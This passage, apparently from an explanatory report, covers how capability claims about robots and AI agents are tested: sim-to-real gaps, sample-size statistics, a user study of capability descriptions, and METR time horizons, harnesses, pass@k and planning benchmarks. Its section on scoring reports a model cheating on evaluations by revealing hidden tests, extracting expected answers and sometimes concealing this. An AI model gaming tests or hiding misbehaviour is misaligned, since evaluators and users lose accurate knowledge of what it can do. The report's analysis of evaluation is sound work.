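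Across the five systems, 126 runs succeeded in simulation, but 57 of these (45 per cent) failed on the real arm. Of the 99 runs that failed in simulation, only 10 succeeded on the real arm. Much of the trouble in one task came from a plastic bin that was far lighter in reality than in the simulator, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. GR00T put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. More simulated runs would have made an assessor more confident in the wrong success rate. The study is small, and Hickok, an independent researcher, used one arm in one room, but the simulated and real arrangements were matched, which makes the comparison unusually direct.

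The simulator did rank all five systems in the right order. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, although its success rates were off by 31 points on average. A cafe owner could therefore use a good simulator to choose between two robots, but not to find out how often the chosen robot will drop a plate.

A policy can succeed less often in simulation than in reality, so Hickok's recommendation to treat simulated success rates as upper limits isn't safe in general. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a policy that successfully stacked dishes in all its real runs did so in only 34 per cent of its simulated ones.

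A simulator can also cause failures itself. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found that after a robot had correctly put an object in a container, the physics engine sometimes detected a false collision and flung the object out. One can left its basket at 22 metres per second. This happened in 40 of one system's 44 failures on five container tasks. With the engine repaired, the system succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 before. A capability description learned in the faulty simulator would be unsound, because it would list an outcome that the real robot does not produce.

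Simulated runs alone cannot support statistically valid conclusions about real performance, so some real trials are necessary. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reaches such conclusions by combining a few real trials with many simulated runs.

### How to word a claim that tests support

Kaur argues that testing is still useful despite these limits. A set of tests without a failure supports a claim if there are enough tests for the failure rate in question, they represent real use, and success carries over to untested situations. For fairly common failures, the number of tests needed is manageable. When the choice is between failure rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, 458 tests without a failure multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by ten. For rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same increase takes about 4,600 tests.

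"The robot does not drop plates" is too strong a claim to make after 1,000 picks without a drop. A more accurate one would be: "From 1 March to 19 April, the robot, running software version 4.2, made 1,000 picks during normal service in this cafe and dropped no plates. The floor was dry throughout. If conditions stay the same, we can be 95 per cent confident that it drops fewer than 3 plates in 1,000 picks." At 20 picks a day, the robot could still drop a plate about every 17 days.

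Stating the untested condition lets the staff work out how much it could matter. If the floor is wet for 5 per cent of picks, and the robot drops every plate on a wet floor, the overall failure rate could be as high as

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.003 = 0.053, or 5.3 per cent.

The staff can check how often the floor is wet without running the robot.

They could also test wet and dry floors separately. If the robot makes 368 picks on each without dropping a plate, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent on both. The claim then holds however often the floor is wet in real use. It still covers only the conditions that someone thought to test, and it no longer applies once the software or the gripper changes.

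## Whether capability descriptions help people predict an agent

Even a correct description can mislead its reader. A new member of the cafe staff may read that the robot needs an empty arm to pick anything up and still send it for a second plate while it is holding the first. Soundness and completeness measure only how well a description matches the agent, so finding errors of this kind requires an experiment with people.

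The Arizona State group reported its experiment in the video-game paper, which appeared at the KR conference on knowledge representation in 2022. *User-Aligned Autonomous Capability Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems* (Verma and Srivastava, 2024) summarises four versions of the group's assessment software and mentions a user study only for the version in the video-game paper.

### The video-game experiment

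Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly divided them into two groups of 54. Everyone read the rules of the Zelda-like game, including that Link loses if he walks into Ganon.

One group read what each of the agent's five keys does. Pressing W, for example, moves Link up one cell if he is facing up and nothing blocks the way. If he is facing another direction, it only turns him upwards. The other group read English descriptions of six capabilities that the software had learned: going next to Ganon, going next to the key, going next to the door, defeating Ganon, picking up the key and opening the door. Participants in both groups also chose a short phrase to summarise each description.

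Each participant then answered five questions. Each question showed two pictures of the game and asked which of five sequences of actions would take Link from the first situation to the second. Both groups saw the same pictures, but the keystroke group chose between strings of keys, about a dozen long in the paper's sample question, while the capability group chose between sequences of capabilities.

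On average, the capability group answered each of the five questions faster, with p-values below 0.05. If the descriptions made no difference to speed, a gap that large would occur less than one time in 20. The group also got more answers right. Verma and colleagues conclude that the descriptions make it easier to analyse and predict what the agent does.

### How strong the result is

The paper tests whether the difference in the time people took could be due to chance, but reports no such test for accuracy. It shows accuracy in a chart, without giving the figures in the text.

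Such a test would matter with groups this small. If about 70 per cent of all answers to a question were right, the two groups would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Even if the true rates were 60 and 80 per cent, an experiment of this size would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Combining the five questions would help, but not as much as asking each question of different people, because someone who finds one question easy will probably find the others easy too.

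The evidence for the difference in speed is stronger, but part of the difference may come from the form of the answers. To check a string of 13 keys, a participant has to work out Link's position and direction after every press. The measured times also leave out the time the capability group spent reading six descriptions before the questions. A user who reads a description to give a single command might save no time.

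Verma and colleagues report discarding 23 responses, which should leave 85 people, but they analyse only 84, with 41 in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. This one-person discrepancy could hardly change the result.

Verma and colleagues added a sixth question that contained its own answer, and excluded everyone who got it wrong. Judging by the numbers they analyse, this removed 13 people from one group and 11 from the other, so it probably didn't favour either. But it means more than a fifth of the participants weren't reading carefully, and the results apply only to the rest. Cafe staff who skim a description during the lunch rush may be more like the people who were excluded.

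### A comparison that favours any summary

The experiment compares capabilities with keystrokes because the paper argues that users learn too little from primitive actions. The results support that argument, but they don't show that people need the preconditions and effects, since almost any higher-level description of the agent would have an advantage over a list of keys.

Participants could probably have managed with much less than the full descriptions. They read that the survey would later refer to each capability by the phrase they had chosen for it, such as "Defeat Ganon". From those phrases, the rules of the game and the two pictures, someone could work out that Link must go next to the key and then pick it up, without remembering any preconditions.

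A third group that saw only the six names would have shown how much the rest of each description contributes. The software's queries are about preconditions and effects, so if names were enough for most users, an assessor could stop much earlier.

The capability group had the harder text in one respect, because its descriptions used general terms such as "the player" and "cell2", while the keystroke descriptions named Link and Ganon directly.

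### How people summarised the descriptions

The phrases that participants chose provide separate evidence. All 43 people in the capability group who passed the attention check picked the right phrase for four of the six capabilities. For "go next to door", 91 per cent were right and the others chose "go next to wall". For "pick key", 84 per cent were right and the others chose "break key", perhaps because the key disappears from its cell whether Link picks it up or breaks it.

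These scores are high, but the task was fairly easy. Six of the eight phrases were correct for one capability or another, so participants could find some of them by elimination. They could also match words. The description of defeating Ganon includes the line "The monster is defeated", which is nearly enough on its own to identify "Defeat Ganon". If all 11 people who failed the attention check had also chosen wrongly, scores of 100 per cent would fall to 80 per cent, and the score for "pick key" would fall from 84 to 67 per cent.

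A correct summary can also be misunderstood. The same description says that the player, Link, is no longer next to the monster after defeating it. Someone might think Link has walked away, when he is still in the same cell and the monster is gone. Planners automatically apply the frame assumption, which is that anything not described as changing stays the same, but people who have never seen a planning language may not. Adding the sentence "The player stays in the same cell" would remove the doubt.

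### Recognising what the agent cannot do

Verma and Srivastava say the research is meant to let users understand the limits of a system's safe operation, but the five questions don't test this. Each asks how Link can reach a certain situation, which suggests that he can. The sample question offers "None of the above", but someone could reject all four sequences without understanding why they fail.

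Verma (2022) gives a better example in a conference talk about the same paper, *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box AI Agents*. If the agent goes to the door and tries to open it without the key, it will reach the door but won't be able to open it. A participant who could predict this would have understood a limit as well as an ability.

Predicting that a plan will fail is probably harder than predicting that it will work. A reader can confirm that a plan works by following it step by step toward the goal, but to see that it will fail, she has to check every condition at every step and notice the one that is false. In the cafe example, the plan "pick up the can, then pick up the plate" looks reasonable until she combines two facts from the description of pick-item, neither of which is a warning by itself.

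Readers may also assume that an agent can handle conditions its description doesn't mention. If a description lists four conditions and none concerns the floor, staff could easily conclude that the robot works on wet floors, even if nobody has tested it there. An experiment could give one group a plain description and another group a version that also lists the untested conditions, then ask both whether they would send the robot across a wet floor.

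The participants also saw only one version of the agent, so the experiment provides no evidence about how best to describe an update. After an update, users have to unlearn what is no longer true. A mission planner who has relied for a year on the rover's ability to take samples with half a charge may keep scheduling them after the rover loses that ability, even if she has read the new description. A short list of changes might help her more than a complete new description, where the change is easy to miss.

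### Prediction and reliance

Someone can correctly predict what an agent will do and still make a bad decision about when to use it. That decision also depends on how much harm a failure would cause and what the alternative is, and a capability description doesn't include either.

Take a member of staff who could fetch a plate herself in 60 seconds. Sending the robot takes her 10 seconds. If it loses its charge, she spends three minutes recharging it, and whenever it fails she has to fetch the plate after all. With the probabilities for pick-item, sending the robot costs her on average

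10 + 0.2 × 180 + 0.3 × 60 = 64 seconds,

which is slightly worse than not using it. If recharging takes one minute instead of three, the average drops to 40 seconds and the robot is worth sending. A different robot that also fails three times in ten, but never loses its charge, would cost her only 28 seconds. So the breakdown of failures matters more here than the 70 per cent success rate, which is the same in all three cases. But few people would do this calculation between two customers.

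*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) comes closer to testing reliance. Participants worked on three tasks, involving reviews, pictures of birds and satellite images. Some worked alone, some had help from an AI system, and some had both the system's help and descriptions of how it behaves. The researchers measured the accuracy of participants' own answers, so a description counted as helpful only if it led to better decisions.

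The descriptions were effective for reviews and birds but not for satellite images. With reviews, people who had the descriptions began about as accurate as people who had only the AI system, then learned to use the descriptions over time. Their accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points per round, or 6 points over ten rounds. With birds, the descriptions helped from the beginning, and accuracy rose by about 0.3 points per round. With satellite images, people who had the descriptions started well ahead of those working alone but ended at about the same level. The paper suggests that the descriptions gave them a head start on things they would have learned anyway.

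These systems were not planning agents, so the sizes of the effects won't apply to a household robot. The differences over time are still a reason for caution about Verma and colleagues' experiment, because they asked five questions in one survey and did not examine learning. Participants might have improved with practice, or the keystroke group might have caught up.

If the satellite result holds for planning agents, it also suggests that descriptions are most useful for warning people about rare outcomes. At 20 picks a day, the cafe robot fails about six times a day, so the staff will soon discover that it is unreliable without reading anything. An outcome that occurs once in 1,000 picks turns up about every 50 days, so the staff will be slow to learn about it from experience. But an assessment with 50 attempts per capability will almost certainly have missed it too.

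### Reading "70 per cent, 20 per cent, 10 per cent"

The Zelda-like game involves no chance, so the experiment can't show whether people would understand a description that includes probabilities, though there are good reasons to expect them to have some trouble.

In the description of pick-item, "70 per cent" means 70 per cent of the attempts in which all four preconditions hold. The phrase alone doesn't make this clear, so a reader could take it to mean that the robot can lift 70 per cent of the items in the cafe, or that it gets 70 per cent of a job done. When the robot has done nothing, it makes sense to try again if the figure refers to attempts, but trying again with the same bowl is a waste of time if it refers to items.

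A version with counts must specify what is counted: "Out of 100 attempts to pick up an item, when the robot has charge, its arm is empty and it is standing at the item, it ends up holding the item about 70 times. About 20 times it loses its charge, and about 10 times nothing happens." This is longer, but it makes clear what the percentages refer to.

Counts also make it easier to follow what happens over several steps. The robot has a 77 per cent chance of picking up an item within two attempts. To work this out from percentages, the reader has to multiply and add, but with counts she can follow the cases through a table.

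| | Holding the item | Lost its charge | Nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, 100 cases | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Second attempt, in the 10 unchanged cases | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Total after two attempts | 77 | 22 | 1 |

The last row also shows why a third attempt is hardly worth planning for. The same approach works for a job with three plates and one attempt at each. Out of 100 such jobs, the robot gets the first plate in 70, the first two in 49 and all three in about 34.

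Users can compare capabilities more easily with percentages than with counts out of different totals. For example, "60 out of 100" has the larger count but is a lower rate than "35 out of 50". If a description uses counts, it should use the same total throughout, such as 100.

However, a fixed total hides how much evidence there is. "About 70 in 100" looks the same whether the assessor watched 50 picks or 5,000. Adding the actual result, "35 of 50 test picks", gives readers a rough idea of how far to trust the figure. This is especially useful for outcomes that never occurred, because "0 per cent broken plates" could lead the staff to believe that the robot never breaks one. "No broken plates in 50 test picks" accurately reports what the assessor saw.

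A system can report its confidence in words instead of numbers, as the robot with five levels from "very bad" to "very good" does. Readers then have to decide how often a robot with "good" confidence succeeds, and they may well disagree.

Counts out of 100, given with the number of tests, are probably the best choice for the cafe. This recommendation is based on what the wording makes explicit, and an experiment would have to confirm that staff who read counts make fewer mistakes.

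### Whose words the description uses

In the video-game experiment, the researchers chose the predicates and wrote them in ordinary English. They did not try to find out how the participants would have described the game. This worked well enough for monsters, keys and doors, which everyone can see in the pictures. A predicate such as "has charge" is less clear, because a user has to know whether a battery at 5 per cent counts.

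Users do not always need to be taught a vocabulary or asked for one. Srivastava and Verma point out in their tutorial that people who work together, such as factory staff, may already share one. They list as future work finding out which notations users can interpret and which suit their needs. The candidates include temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "the robot never moves while a person is within a metre", and Bayesian networks, diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another.

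A user's picture of the agent may become inaccurate even when the vocabulary is familiar. The tutorial describes a program that addresses the reverse problem, Marshal, by Dan Bryce, J. Benton and Michael Boldt (2016). Marshal tries to keep a formal description in line with a domain expert's changing understanding by examining plans the expert believes are valid and asking questions about them. In the evaluation, the expert's understanding changed six times, with 108 plans after each change. Marshal learned the changes better when it could ask questions than from the plans alone.

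With up to three questions per plan, that comes to as many as 1,944 answers, far too many to ask of cafe staff. But a few well-chosen questions could show whether someone has understood a description. The method is the same as in a distinguishing query, except that the user answers instead of the agent. The assessor picks a plan for which the correct reading and a likely misreading lead to different predictions, such as picking up a can and then a plate, and asks the user whether it will work. A user who says yes has probably missed the condition about the empty arm, so the assessor knows which sentence to explain.

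### What a more demanding experiment would need

An experiment that separated these questions would need at least three groups: one given only the names of the capabilities, one given names and success rates, and one given full descriptions. All three should see the same answers, so that no group is faster because it has less to read. Some tasks should be impossible, and some should ask participants to choose between using the agent and doing the job themselves, with payment based on the result.

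Such an experiment would need about 81 people per group, or roughly 240 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 80 per cent correct on a single question. If a fifth of them failed an attention check, as in the video-game experiment, the researchers would have to recruit about 300. That is less than three times the number Verma and colleagues recruited, and the participants could take part online. Testing whether people remember the description a month later, or notice that an update has made it wrong, would take longer but would not require many more people.

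## What changes when the agent is built on a language model

Unlike the cafe robot, a holiday assistant that runs on a large language model has no short list of commands or small set of predicates. Its user types "find me a quiet hotel near the conference that I can cancel", and the assistant searches websites, reads them, fills in forms and perhaps pays. Most of the methods described so far would need substantial changes to work on it. People who evaluate such agents in 2026 mostly publish scores instead of descriptions of what the agents can do.

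### Assumptions that fail

QACE needs named commands because each command gives it blanks to fill in. The assistant accepts any sentence, and two sentences with the same meaning can lead to different behaviour. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) studied agents on three benchmarks, varying the tasks without changing their meaning. They found that minor variations could make an agent's whole strategy break down even though it had the knowledge the task required. An assessor who has tested "book a room" may therefore also have to test "reserve me somewhere to stay". This problem does not arise with a named command such as pick-item.

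The assistant's states are web pages and files, which have no agreed predicates. Someone would have to write a program to decide from a hotel's page whether "the rate is refundable" is true, and it might stop working when the hotel redesigns its site. Other relevant facts, such as what the assistant has kept from earlier in the conversation, aren't on the page.

It is also difficult to change one fact and keep the rest the same, since nobody can put the last room back on sale to repeat a test. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of web benchmark: artificial pages with toy forms, copies of real websites, and live sites. REAL, a benchmark that uses copies, recreates eleven websites as fixed snapshots. An assessor can reset a copy as often as necessary, but a copy has the same weakness as any simulator.

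Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request on the same page can lead to different actions. This randomness alone would not rule out QACE, which was designed for outcomes that vary by chance. But QACE assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, and the provider can replace the model behind the assistant overnight without the user doing anything.

### Time horizons

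The best-known capability claims for language-model agents are time horizons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task in a collection, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

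where t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is one half. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

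On METR's original task collection, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points determine the whole curve, with b at about 0.58.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
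| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

The seven-second estimate is unreliable because the curve is a poor guide so far from its midpoint. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and any broken tasks could distort the result. Still, a user who needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 learns almost nothing from the figure of "nearly five hours".

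The 27-minute horizon is less reliable than it looks. METR (2026) explains that a two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. If a new model improves only on very long tasks, the curve flattens and the model's 80% horizon can fall, even though the model is no worse at any task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with human time outside that range. Because 27 minutes falls within the range, a small change in the success rate could move the horizon by many minutes.

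A model's estimated time horizon also depends on the tasks used to test it. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and changed its testing software. METR (2026) reports that the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes and the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214, although neither model had changed. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 still ran from about 3 to 12 hours.

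By May 2026 METR was warning that its collection could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It published a successor on 20 November, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A headline like that should state the success level, because the horizons for Opus 4.5 at two success levels differ by a factor of almost 11.

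The update also includes work that software cannot score automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful.

### From an average to one task

A programmer who wants an agent to fix a bug should first estimate how long the repair would take a skilled person who had never seen the code, because METR's times come from people without that familiarity. A repair that would take her 30 minutes might take a newcomer two hours.

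GPT-5's horizon on the original collection was about 2 hours 17 minutes, so it would complete roughly half of the tasks that take an expert about that long. Its chance of fixing her bug may still be far from even, because success varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

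She can therefore learn more from one trial run than from the published horizon. If the agent succeeds on the mixed tasks half the time, a single success raises the chance that the next run succeeds from 50 to 83 per cent, and a single failure lowers it to 17 per cent. After three successes in a row, the chance is 94 per cent. With the cafe robot, whose picks fail by chance, one success does not change the estimate.

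These figures are slightly too optimistic. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a true success rate of 61 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all six, so some of the "always" tasks are probably mixed. A trial run also has to be harmless. The programmer can test the agent on a copy of her code, but a holiday assistant that pays for the wrong hotel during a trial has spent real money.

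The kind of task may matter more than its length. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

OpenAI's figures for its own research staff also show success varying more by kind of work than by task length. The Russian technology site iXBT reports them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The company's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35 per cent of those that would take 4 to 8 hours. By kind of work, the rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring the training of models to 25 per cent for writing the code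 that runs them. The rate for the shorter tasks has risen from 23 to 46 per cent since March, but this isn't a reliable measure of progress, because OpenAI measured it itself and its staff may have handed over different tasks as the agents improved.

Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work, because evaluators favour tasks that software can mark as right or wrong. METR partly agrees. It has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

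### Who decides what counts as success

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a time horizon can depend on how the runs are scored. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case it hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests it would later have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three results from the same runs.

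| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

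In an invented example, an agent solves the problem honestly in 50 of 100 runs, cheats in 20 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 62.5 per cent if the assessor leaves out the runs with cheating, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. A user who accepts any program that passes her tests will accept 70 results, but 20 of those, or 29 per cent, will not do what she wanted. She will think the agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time, when it actually does what she wanted 50 per cent of the time. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so her own rate may differ from the assessor's.

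### The software around the model

A language model only produces text. Other software, called a harness, gives the model information about the task, carries out the actions specified in that text, and determines how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input. An agent's published results therefore depend on both the model and the harness.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

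| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures people usually quote, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap is at least 36 points. The score compares the model's performance with a human baseline for how few actions each game requires, so neither figure is a success rate.

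OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the problem. The harness used at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the effect is large.

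Comparing scores from different harnesses can easily mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9 per cent circulated next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, which is still a big improvement over Sol but a much smaller one.

The effect is sometimes smaller. When METR compared its old and new testing software on the same tasks, two of five models scored significantly better with the old one. One of them, o3, had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new.

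ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and treats them as serving different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Someone deciding whether to use a particular product needs a result from a harness like the one inside it. OpenAI states that ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex use the two settings, but another company's holiday assistant could run the same model without them. ARC Prize also notes that its games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, so even a score of 99.9 per cent is little evidence of how well an agent would do at a task where the same action can have different results.

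### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which researchers call pass@k. Its chance of succeeding in all k attempts is p^k, which they write as pass^k. With p = 0.7 and k = 5, pass@k is 99.8 per cent and pass^k is 17 per cent.

Pass@k suits a user who can recognise a good result and easily discard the others, such as a programmer with reliable tests. Pass^k is the relevant figure when every attempt has consequences, as when an assistant books trips for five employees and must get all five right.

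Neither measure can be calculated from an average over many tasks. Two agents could each succeed in half of all runs, for example, even if one had a 50% chance of success on every task and the other had GPT-5's pattern of thirds.

| | Even chance on every task | A third always, a third never, a third half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| At least once in five attempts | 97% | 66% |
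| Every time in five attempts | 3% | 34% |

Retrying works well for the first agent and much less well for the second, which keeps failing at the same tasks. But the second is far better for a user who can find out which tasks it handles and give it only those.

An assessor with few runs should estimate an agent's chance of succeeding five times out of five from the share of all possible groups of five runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, 252 different groups of five can be drawn from those runs, and 21 of them contain only successes, which gives an estimate of 8 per cent. This method is correct on average over many such assessments. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power (0.7^5) gives 17 per cent, and that calculation tends to come out too high.

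Counting successes also doesn't show how the agent achieved them. Raj and colleagues compare the sequences of actions in different runs as well as the final outputs, and report that this reveals problems far more readily than pass@1, the success rate for single attempts. An assistant that finds the right hotel through different steps each time may be close to failing even if it has always succeeded so far, although a user who only wants the hotel could reasonably ignore the variation.

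### Testing the plan separately

A success rate doesn't distinguish a bad plan from a good plan that went wrong. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) therefore examines the plans themselves. It tested 12 models on 4,209 planning cases from 22 domains, and another language model judged most of the answers. GPT-5's results show what the benchmark's five parts measure.

| Part | Cases | What the model has to do | GPT-5 |
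|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 1,109 | Write a complete plan before acting | 74.5% correct |
| Next steps | 900 | Continue a partly finished task | 77.4% correct |
| Irrelevant tools | 1,500 | Plan with 2 to 10 useless tools added | 67.0% correct |
| Broken tool | 300 | Switch to a substitute after an error | 76.3% switched |
| Unsolvable task | 400 | Refuse | 40–89% refused |

Extra tools reduced accuracy most when models had to produce whole plans. On matched tasks, adding useless tools cut GPT-5's share of correct whole plans from 77 to 55 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on next-step decisions by only 7 points. A holiday assistant could therefore get worse at planning when its developer connects it to more services. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be less affected.

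Sun and colleagues also ran some of the plans in two simulated environments, with three models. One round of criticism and revision improved the results in every case, but by much less than it raised the share of plans judged correct. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in one environment, that share rose from 43 to 83.5 per cent, while the average reward for carrying out the plans rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. The revisions may have made the plans more likely to be judged correct without making them much more useful for the task, or the model may have had trouble following the revised plans.

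According to the paper, the benchmark does not model random transitions or the likelihood of an action's outcomes. A model can get full marks for a plan to book a refundable room, but the score won't reflect the chance that the payment page times out. In QACE's terms, the benchmark tests whether the agent orders its actions sensibly and respects their preconditions, but it leaves out outcome probabilities.

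### Asking the agent whether it will succeed

Language-model agents can answer questions about themselves in plain English, so a user might ask the agent whether it can do a task. The answer is a forecast, and an assessor can test it like any other by recording the stated probability, running the task and comparing the probability with the result.

Such a forecast has to be calibrated, which means that tasks given an 80 per cent chance succeed about 80 per cent of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because an agent with the pattern of thirds could answer "50 per cent" to every question and be perfectly calibrated, but its user would learn nothing about her own task. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result, is lower for forecasts that separate likely successes from likely failures. Always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25, while an agent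 that could tell the three groups apart would score 0.08.

A user can't treat an agent's willingness to start a task as evidence that the task is possible. Refusing an impossible task is a crude forecast of failure, and models did this unevenly in the Agent Planning Benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72 per cent of tasks with contradictory requirements but only 16 per cent of those for which the researchers had removed a necessary tool, and it produced plans for the rest. GPT-5 refused 75 per cent of the tasks with a missing tool but only 40 per cent of those with missing information.

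She also should not rely on the agent's own account of its work. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol mentions that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. Outside checks are safer. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* (2026) describes automated checks that compare each factual claim in an agent's report with a trusted set of documents and store the verdicts in an audit trail. For a holiday assistant, such a check could confirm that the hotel's terms promise free cancellation. So far the project covers only whether sources support an agent's claims, and it does not predict whether the next booking will succeed.

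### When the provider changes the model

Users of a hosted language model can't inspect it the way someone at the cafe can inspect its worn gripper. The provider may replace the model or the harness without changing the product's name, and the old version may disappear. When METR updated its time horizons, it re-estimated them for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

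Such changes can be hard to interpret, as two versions of GPT-4 show. On METR's original collection of tasks, version 0314 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and version 1106 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, an apparent improvement of more than half. On the enlarged collection, the horizons were 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. The uncertainty intervals overlapped heavily both times, so the improvement may not have been real, or it may have been limited to tasks that METR later removed or changed.

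Published evaluations also go out of date quickly. METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with 10 business days of access before the model's release in September. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra the same month, and by late November it had released Astra 6.2, as the newsletter writer Zvi notes in *AI #196*. The marking can change too, as Sun and colleagues warn that the provider of the proprietary model they used as their main judge can update it.

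Where a provider offers dated versions, a user can choose one and keep it until the provider withdraws it. Otherwise she can check for changes by running a fixed set of her own tasks every day. Tasks the agent almost always completes work best, because they rarely fail by chance. With 20 tasks that each succeed 98 per cent of the time, three or more would fail by chance on the same day about once in 140 days. If an update cut the success rate to 80 per cent, she would have a 79 per cent chance of seeing at least three failures on the first day. She would need far more runs to detect a similar drop in tasks that succeed half the time. Failures could also have another cause, such as a website that is down. The set would not reveal new abilities or the loss of abilities it doesn't test.

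### Towards readable descriptions

Users can't learn from any of these scores what must be true before the agent can do a particular thing. Bramblett and colleagues' descriptions of agents that use small language models come closer to giving these conditions. Defining a capability by its intent also suits an assistant that has no command list. For example, "a refundable room is booked for these dates" could be one capability, however the user phrases the request. But describing each state separately would be far harder for a booking site than for a grid of keys and doors.

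Language models might help supply the missing vocabulary. ARC Prize found that Astra kept notes on the games in a compact notation of its own, recording objects, rules and unfinished plans. One note gives the player's position and adds "empty, facing west". Both are predicates, and the human-written vocabulary for the Zelda-like game left out the second, the direction the player faces. With a tool for running code, Astra also wrote programs that modelled a game and checked their predictions against what happened. The notes describe the games, not Astra's abilities, and a user would need them translated because Astra wrote them for its own use.

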